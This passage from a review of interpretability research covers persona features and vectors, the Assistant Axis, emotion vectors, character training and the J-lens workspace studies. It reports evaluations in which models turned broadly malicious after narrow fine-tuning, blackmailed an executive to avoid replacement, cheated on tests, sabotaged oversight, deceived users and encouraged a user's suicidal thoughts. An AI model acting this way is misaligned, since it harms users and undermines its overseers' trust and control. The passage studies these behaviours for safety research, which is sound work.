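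A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including villains. These results suggest that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the villain, which is an easy way for the model to fit the new examples because a villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice. This would explain why the model also starts behaving like a villain in other ways. Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that fine-tuning wears away safety training.

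The effect was easy to reverse. Just 35 small training steps on secure code reduced the misalignment score of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to programming, reduced it to 0.5%.

### What the feature predicted

Emergent misalignment is the strongest case so far in which a macroscopic variable predicts something that a list of changed weights would not. Fine-tuning on bad health advice and rewarding insecure code presumably change different weights by different amounts, and someone with both lists would have no obvious way to tell that both models had become malicious. The feature briefly describes what the models have in common.

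The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The models became measurably misaligned once bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. The feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

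A useful description of what changed would need several variables, though still far fewer than the number of weights. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for satire did cause factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly bad advice, models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers and showed more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. No single feature matched the full pattern of misbehaviour in any model.

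The researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, which they wouldn't in a real audit. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that had risen most. But they needed the questions to find which of these features affected behaviour. They also compared each model before and after a brief, narrow round of training, whereas a developer's full training process changes many things at once.

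The toxic persona is a single dictionary feature that researchers found with a standard microscopic tool. It is also a macroscopic variable because it influences a wide range of behaviour.

### Persona vectors

Researchers don't need a dictionary if they already know which trait they want to study. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are also differences in means, but an automated process builds them from a plain-language description of the trait. The traits included "evil", sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up.

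Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, highlight the finding that the same vectors were involved whether a trait came from instructions in the prompt, examples of the trait or fine-tuning. This suggests that the vectors are more than a convenient way to steer a model, since there would otherwise be little reason to expect such different causes to act through them. Chen and colleagues also found that the vector for "evil" could be decomposed into finer dictionary features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, so the trait seems to be a combination of smaller parts.

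Researchers can use these vectors to monitor a model, suppress a trait after training, or steer the model during training so it doesn't acquire the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes later work that made two vectors for each of the Big Five personality traits and combined them to control several traits at once.

Combining trait vectors is simple only if they are at right angles. Suppose the direction for warmth is (1, 0) and the direction for sycophancy is (2, 1). Adding 1 to the warmth score by moving along the warmth direction also adds about 0.89 to the sycophancy score, because the two directions overlap. Traits may also affect each other later in the computation, even if their directions don't overlap.

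### The Assistant as a position

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked how a model's usual character relates to the others it can play. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each give 1,200 responses in each of 275 roles, including lawyer, jester and ghost. They discarded responses that didn't fit the role, averaged the activations from the rest, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

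Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main direction had bards, ghosts and hermits at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' default character, the helpful Assistant, was near the consulta​nts' end. The researchers therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the mean activation of the default character minus the mean over all the roles.

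When researchers assigned Qwen the role of an economist and steered it away from the Assistant end, its output described being born in São Paulo. Without steering, its output named Alibaba as its developer. Steering further from the Assistant end often produced a mystical, theatrical style. The axis also affects models that haven't been trained as assistants. Steering them towards the Assistant end makes their self-descriptions more like those of a therapist or a consultant. This suggests that developers build the Assistant largely out of human characters the model has already learned.

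In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position, and Lu and colleagues concluded that this message matters more than the model's previous position. So the position doesn't satisfy the coarse-graining condition by itself, because predicting its next value also requires knowing what the user is about to say.

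The further a model was from the Assistant end of the axis after one exchange, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. These would account for only about 15–27% of the variation, so distance from the Assistant is a rough guide to harmful behavior. For example, angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers.

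Lu and colleagues then tested a gentler intervention than ordinary steering, which changes an activation only if its score is below a minimum τ:

**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** has length one. If **v** = (1, 0) and τ = 1, an activation of (0.4, 3) becomes (1, 3), while (1.5, 3) does not change. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical value, so the intervention mostly kept the score in a range that the model reaches without intervention, which makes the result more informative about normal behaviour than a large push would be. In Qwen and Llama, the intervention cut harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ by comparing results on these same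 tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

Together, these directions accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. The rest probably reflects what the responses are about and how the model phrases them. Lu and colleagues think a single linear direction probably can't represent the Assistant, and suspect that part of the character is in the weights and never appears in the activations. They didn't test any of the most capable models or any trained to reason at length.

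### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. To reduce differences unrelated to emotion, they also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

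The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken a painkiller and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000 in an otherwise identical message. The two main directions among the vectors corresponded to how pleasant and how intense an emotion is, which are also the main dimensions in psychologists' studies of people. This didn't surprise the researchers, since even simple models of word meaning might show the same pattern.

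In a more demanding test, the researchers took 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in each possible pair. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to be popular, and those that activated "hostile" tended to be unpopular. The researchers then steered with 35 vectors while the model read about some of the activities. How closely a vector had tracked the model's preferences before steering predicted how much steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. This is a good reply to the objection that steering creates effects unrelated to normal behaviour.

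The vectors also affected serious misbehaviour. In one test, the model is an email assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. The researchers then added or subtracted vectors with 5% of the typical size of the model's activations:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
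|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

The researchers also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one example with the vector added, the model cheated but its text showed no sign of desperation, so measuring the vector could have revealed something that a person reading the transcript would have missed.

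But steering harder towards an emotion doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, while adding a lot reduced it, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on how pleasant an emotion is. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher, so developers who tried to reduce sycophancy or harshness could easily increase the other.

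These vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the next few words, and don't seem to represent lasting moods. They track the emotions of the user and fictional characters as well as those of the Assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect a character's underlying emotion even when the character wasn't expressing it. The probe did well on the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to passages with little emotional content. Instead of keeping a lasting representation of someone's emotion, the model may retrieve it from earlier parts of the conversation when it becomes relevant. None of this shows that the model feels anything, as the researchers say explicitly.

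Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* suggests that these results could support a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models. It notes that researchers can inspect every component of a model but still don't know the principles by which the components work together. Emotion vectors don't supply those principles. Experiments show that raising "desperate" leads to more cheating, but not which circuits connect the two.

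### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah give a more general account of why such variables exist. Their persona selection model extends the explanation of emergent misalignment to a model's ordinary behaviour. In their account, a model learns to imitate characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of what users see. The researchers credit the idea to earlier writers; they named it and gathered the evidence.

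According to this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Suppose a model starts with a 99% chance that the Assistant is well-meaning and a 1% chance that it is malicious. A well-meaning assistant inserts a security hole without being asked 0.1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice is

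(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, so the probability would stay near 1%. This could explain why models trained on the same insecure code don't become broadly misaligned if the prompts explicitly request it. The calculation is only an illustration, because Marks and colleagues think real training is probably not as simple as updating probabilities.

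They also discuss behaviour that doesn't resemble any human character's, such as a model stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They argue that the model is trying to play a sensible character but isn't capable enough to do it properly. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any strange behaviour could be explained this way. They warn that the interpretability evidence may be biased, because features that survive from a model's original training may be easier to understand than features it acquires later.

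For safety, the main uncertainty is whether the Assistant's character explains everything the model does. An experiment described by Marks and colleagues suggests it may not. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless task and a very harmful one. The model completed the user's message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model usually treated the two results as about equally likely. The Assistant's preferences somehow affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

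Another possibility is a mechanism that chooses between characters. If developers trained a model to keep people talking, it might learn to switch to whichever character a particular user found most engaging. None of those characters would need to have the goal of keeping people talking, so measuring their traits would not reveal it. Marks and colleagues think mechanisms outside the characters may become more likely as developers do more training after pretraining. But they didn't notice the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when the amount of such training grew substantially.

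### How far character training reaches

If a few variables control a model's character, training that improves them should improve behaviour in many situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such improvements spread by measuring how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, after different kinds of training, in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

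| Training examples | Amount of text | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

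Examples of good behaviour had little effect without the reasoning behind it. Training on advice to users facing dilemmas was as effective as training on 28 times as much text about situations similar to the test, even though the dilemmas were not Claude's own. It also led to better results on a broader assessment of alignment. Training directly on situations like those in the test lowered the misalignment rate on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

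The team also tried training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had a different name, which suggests its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

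The persona selection model can explain why it helps to include reasons in training examples. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone might have good values, or it might have learned only to avoid this kind of trap. If the assistant also says why blackmail is wrong, good values become the more likely explanation. It is less clear why training on insecure code changes more than the code a model writes.

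In December, Lindsey (2026) summarised Anthropic's experience more pessimistically in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which include both narrow and broad effects, but it suggests that broad effects are hard to achieve reliably. The results in *Teaching Claude Why* are rates of behaviour, so they don't establish which internal variables the training changed. Researchers could investigate this by comparing trait-vector scores before and after training, including on prompts unlike the training examples. If the scores changed only on familiar prompts, the training would probably have taught the model a local habit without changing its general character.

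## A shared workspace inside language models

A trait score describes the character a model is playing but gives little information about what the model is working out at a given moment. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, though the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argue that large language models keep such intermediate results in a common format that many parts of the network can use. They compare this format to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. If they are right, their account describes a model's functional organisation at a macroscopic level.

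### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping balance, that work in parallel and outside awareness. A piece of information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all the processors. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop a version of the theory based on neurons. They explain the theory in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of three reviews that Anthropic invited. In their version, information enters the workspace suddenly. A faint stimulus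 causes a small wave of activity that dies away, while a slightly stronger one causes activity across much of the brain, a response they call ignition.

Gurnee and colleagues derived five properties to look for in a language model. The model should be able to put the contents of its workspace into words, change them when instructed, reason with them silently, and use the same contents for many different tasks. It should also be able to do routine tasks without them. The researchers searched for representations that the model could put into words, then tested whether these had the other four properties.

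They claim only that models have something that works like conscious access in people. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they don't claim that models reproduce the whole architecture the theory ascribes to the brain.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The researchers wanted to find representations that a model can put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's later output. They used it to identify which words an activation makes more likely, immediately or later in the text.

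Suppose h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t. A small change to this vector alters the residual stream in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, and within each passage over every token t and every token t′ from t onwards:

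J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study's main model, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

Averaging over contexts separates an activation's general effect on a model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose moving an activation in a certain direction raises the score of "soccer" by 2 in each of three passages and changes the score of "Brazil" by +6, −3 and −3. The average effects are 2 for "soccer" and 0 for "Brazil", so the direction represents soccer.

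To get words from an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix W_U, which the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of tokens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that on average does most to make the model produce that token now or later.

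Two older methods also translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly to intermediate layers, as if every layer used the same coordinates. It works fairly well in later layers but gives meaningless fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output from each layer, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question whose answer was "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the researchers don't see this as a defect because they wanted the intermediate steps.

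### What the J-space is

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce any activation. The researchers therefore restrict the J-space to sparse combinations, which are sums of positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

The J-space is a union of cones, not a linear subspace such as a line or plane through the origin. Suppose activations have two dimensions, the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and each point must be a nonnegative multiple of one of them. The J-space then consists of three half-lines that start at the origin. A subspace would contain the sum of any two of its points, but (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) is on none of the half-lines. If each point may combine 25 vectors instead of using one, the half-lines become 25-dimensional cones, one for each choice of 25 tokens.

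Any activation is the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. In the example, (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The J-space part has 90% of the squared length here, but in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The study's main experiment swaps the amounts of two vectors in an activation. For example, if an activation contains 5 units of the "soccer" vector and 1 unit of the "rugby" vector, the researchers change these to 1 and 5, leave everything else unchanged, and observe what the model does.

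### Putting contents into words and controlling them

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high on the J-lens list just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer vector with the rugby vector, it answered "Rugby". This is unsurprising, because the J-lens selects vectors for their effect on words.

To make the test harder, the researchers built concept vectors without the J-lens. They recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88%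 for pure J-lens vectors. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainders had no effect, so the 5% had also depended on the J-space.

Another experiment tested whether the model could report a concept it wasn't about to mention. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, and added the "lightning" vector while it read this message. The model didn't produce the word "lightning" until the part of its answer where it named the thought.

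Instructions also changed the contents of the J-space. The model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens token in several layers. When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in some layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied text contained no trace of either task.

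This control is imperfect. Mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it did. Compared with a mention alone, telling the model not to think about the concept barely reduced its presence, but telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did reduce it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

Instructions seem to affect the J-space more than they affect the rest of the activation. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" moved up the J-lens list. They also trained a probe to tell the two languages apart and removed its J-space component. The instruction barely changed this probe's output, although real Python code changed it a lot.

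### Silent reasoning

On the question about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens list included "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step each, such swaps changed the answer as predicted in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

These swaps might have changed the answer directly, because the "spider" vector could contain some of the "8" vector, and swapping spider for ant would then insert some "6". To test this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network, before the model had computed the answer.

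They also repeated the comparison between the J-space and the remainder, again using vectors found without the J-lens. They measured success differently in the tests of report and reasoning, so results can be compared only within each column.

| What the researchers swapped | Named the new item (top five answers) | Gave the new answer in two-step reasoning (top answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
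| J-space part of a concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part of the reasoning vectors accounted for only about 10–15% of their variance, but swapping it worked as well as swapping pure J-lens vectors.

In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order through successive layers of Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Causal abstraction would require these results if the model adds, doubles and adds again.

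However, swapping 4 or 17 for other numbers had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. The J-space therefore doesn't satisfy the coarse-graining condition by itself, because its later contents depend partly on computation outside it. When the researchers built an attribution graph out of J-lens vectors, most of the influence on the output also passed through parts of the activation that the vectors didn't capture.

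### One representation, many uses

If the J-space is a common format, a single swap within it should change the answers to many different questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave the answer for China each time, although different circuits presumably retrieve each fact.

Nanda, who wrote another of the invited reviews, explains why a model might develop such a format. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball before the text shows whether his sport will be relevant. Many later circuits might need this fact, and they would also need to treat other basketball players the same way. It is therefore efficient to represent "basketball" in one consistent direction that any of these circuits can read.

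Results were mixed across a broader set of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with numbers. It tended to fail when the original word had been only weakly present in the J-space. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't match the J-lens vectors for number words.

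### Tasks that don't need the J-space

The clearest evidence that the J-space has a special role is that some tasks do not depend on it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the accompanying question.

- When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French".
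- When they asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.
- When they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish.
- When they inserted a French sentence into the passage and asked whether the language changed partway through, it still answered yes.

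Across eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer of the first two kinds and hardly any of the others. The word "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the J-lens lists for all four tasks, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it.

The swap covered only the question, so the model could still have picked up the language from the passage. In a second experiment, the researchers intervened at every token. They used text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires a model to keep track of how many characters it has written. While the model continued the text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't affect where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first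 letter of the number, numbers appeared even more often, although the model never wrote one, and the swap changed its answer from F to S.

Dehaene and Naccache suggested a related test from psychology. For example, a text implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the workspace hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country.

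Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed most of the J-space by removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the strongest suppression, and its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

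The researchers call the tasks a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", but this is partly a definition, since they can't predict whether a new task will need it.

### Where the J-space is and how much it holds

The J-space has meaningful contents only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. In earlier layers the J-lens lists are mostly noise, and in the last few they only predict the next token. In between, the same words tend to stay near the top of the list from one token to the next, as one would expect if they represented a continuing topic or task.

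About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical token in these layers. So few vectors are far easier to read than the hundreds of dictionary features or thousands of neurons that other methods find, and many of the 25 words are variations on one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the J-space at any time, with one or two in any layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them were in the J-space after it had read the first few, including ones it hadn't read yet. The model seems to represent the category by activating many of its members. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

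The researchers also studied how the J-space connects to the rest of the model. The layers' neurons amplified J-lens vectors by up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-space contents from one token to others. When the team switched off the 1% of heads that did this best, the model reported an implanted thought 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no such fall. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so these heads matter much more for moving J-space contents than for ordinary text prediction.

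### What later training adds

A model trained only to predict text already has a J-space, and training it as an assistant changes what the J-space contains. In one comparison, a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added that the pain was gone. While reading this, the trained assistant had "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in its J-space, whereas the model before assistant training had "pain", "now" and "feels". Both gave similar replies, but only the assistant had begun to assess the danger while reading the message.

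In the trained assistant, the J-space also contains reactions to the model's own behaviour. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, then wrote the start of an answer that committed it to the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, though the model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

In another test, the researchers told a model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, both before and after assistant training. Both versions failed, but words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-space in 93% of trials after training, compared with 17% before, and "damn" appeared in 82%, compared with 30%. The researchers tentatively interpret this as a sign that the model monitors itself. They haven't shown that the failure causes these words to appear, and the instruction alone might produce them.

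### Training a model on answers it never has to give

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random turn.
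2. They added a request to reflect, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had it write a reflection on the task in its own words.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

The training rewarded only the model's reflections, not its actions on the tasks. The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In 27 test cases, the model had to write a progress report after an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and inserted one itself. In another 100 cases, the model played a professional whose instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. Scores run from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for complete deception.

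After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-space on these tests. To test whether they mattered, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for such words from both versions of the model.

| Test | Original model | Trained model | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
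| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the first test, removing the words undid most of the improvement without affecting the original model. The second result is weaker, because removing the words made both models more deceptive and left about three quarters of the gap between them. Much of what the model had learned for those cases must therefore be somewhere else, or in words that weren't on the researchers' list.

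Nanda liked the method but thought it provided little evidence for the workspace account in particular, since other theories of how models work could also have suggested the method. He also cautioned that when experiments remove words from a model and then read what it writes, the removal may only stop the model from using those words, which then changes the rest of the text. The original model's score on the first test didn't change, which makes this less likely for that test but doesn't rule it out.

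### Is it a workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark but list several differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The brain has feedback loops that can sustain a thought indefinitely, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. They suggest that the transformer's succession of layers and its ability to read back its own output may partly make up for this. They also expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same neurons as the model's other processing.

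Their main concern was that an early draft of the study showed that the J-space had limited room, but not that contents entered it suddenly, which is called ignition. In response, Anthropic's researchers gave the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the blend crossed a threshold. This experiment is especially useful because its main measurement doesn't rely on the J-lens, yet it showed a change at the depth where the J-lens lists become meaningful. But the rest of the activation switched too, only slightly less sharply, so this behaviour isn't unique to the J-space.

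There is also some evidence that concepts and calculations compete for the workspace. Two concepts appeared in the J-space at the same token about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and the answer to a silent calculation almost never did. When the model had to hold a concept in mind while calculating, the share of trials in which the answer appeared at all fell from 95% to 72%. Dehaene and Naccache thought these results pointed to a limited workspace, but were unsure how similar its limits were to a person's.

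In the remaining review, Patrick Butlin and colleagues of Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some representations in a model are available for report and reasoning. A stronger one is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires. They find strong evidence for the weakest claim but only suggestive evidence for a stream, since a model might use one set of representations for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with little connection between them, and the J-lens would find both. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't show that the rest of the model consists of modules, as the strongest claim requires.

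Butlin and colleagues also point out that some of the results may follow from how the J-lens works. It selects vectors for their effect on later output, so large effects are to be expected. Suppose the layers after some point multiply the first number in an activation by 10 and leave the second unchanged, and a word's row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 1). The word's J-lens vector is then (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the amplified number. The same would be true of most words, so J-lens vectors would appear strongly amplified even in a network with no workspace.

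This objection weakens the findings about amplification and, to some extent, those about attention heads, but it does much less to explain the selective effects. The definition of the J-lens does not imply that swapping Spanish for French should change the model's answer about currency but not the language it writes in. If anything, we would expect vectors chosen for their effect on output to disturb the writing more. Butlin and colleagues agree that the central finding is neither trivial nor predictable.

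### Replications on other models

Nanda and two collaborators, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying | Moderate success |
| Distinct bands of layers | Similar, but less clear |
| Intermediate steps in other languages | Replicated |
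| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step |
| Planning rhymes and silent arithmetic | Failed |

The result for factual questions matters most, because those swaps were among the best evidence that the J-space takes part in reasoning. If a model represents Paris as roughly "France" plus "capital city", swapping France for another country would change the answer even if the model never used France as a step. Nanda suspects that this happened because the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to his team's mistakes or the model's weaker abilities. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. He doubts that every detail of its structure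 will hold in other models and doesn't take a strong position on whether it resembles the brain's workspace.

His team also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the J-space when the model read ambiguous text, such as a line that might or might not come from a poem. When the researchers steered the model away from them, it more often missed puns and failed to continue rhymes. The result is preliminary because they tested only a few hand-picked prompts, but it suggests that the J-space can contain a description of what the model is doing as well as the concepts it is using.

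The blog post *J lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a less successful attempt on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large commercial models and left open whether smaller ones have a workspace, so a failure on GPT-2 doesn't contradict their results. But it is a reason to be cautious about treating the J-space as a general property of transformers.

More replications should follow, because the method needs little data or computing time. The J-lens worked nearly as well with ten passages as with 1,000, and Nanda's team computed a rough version for a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models and a variant that calculates effects on later layers differently.

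### What the lens can't read

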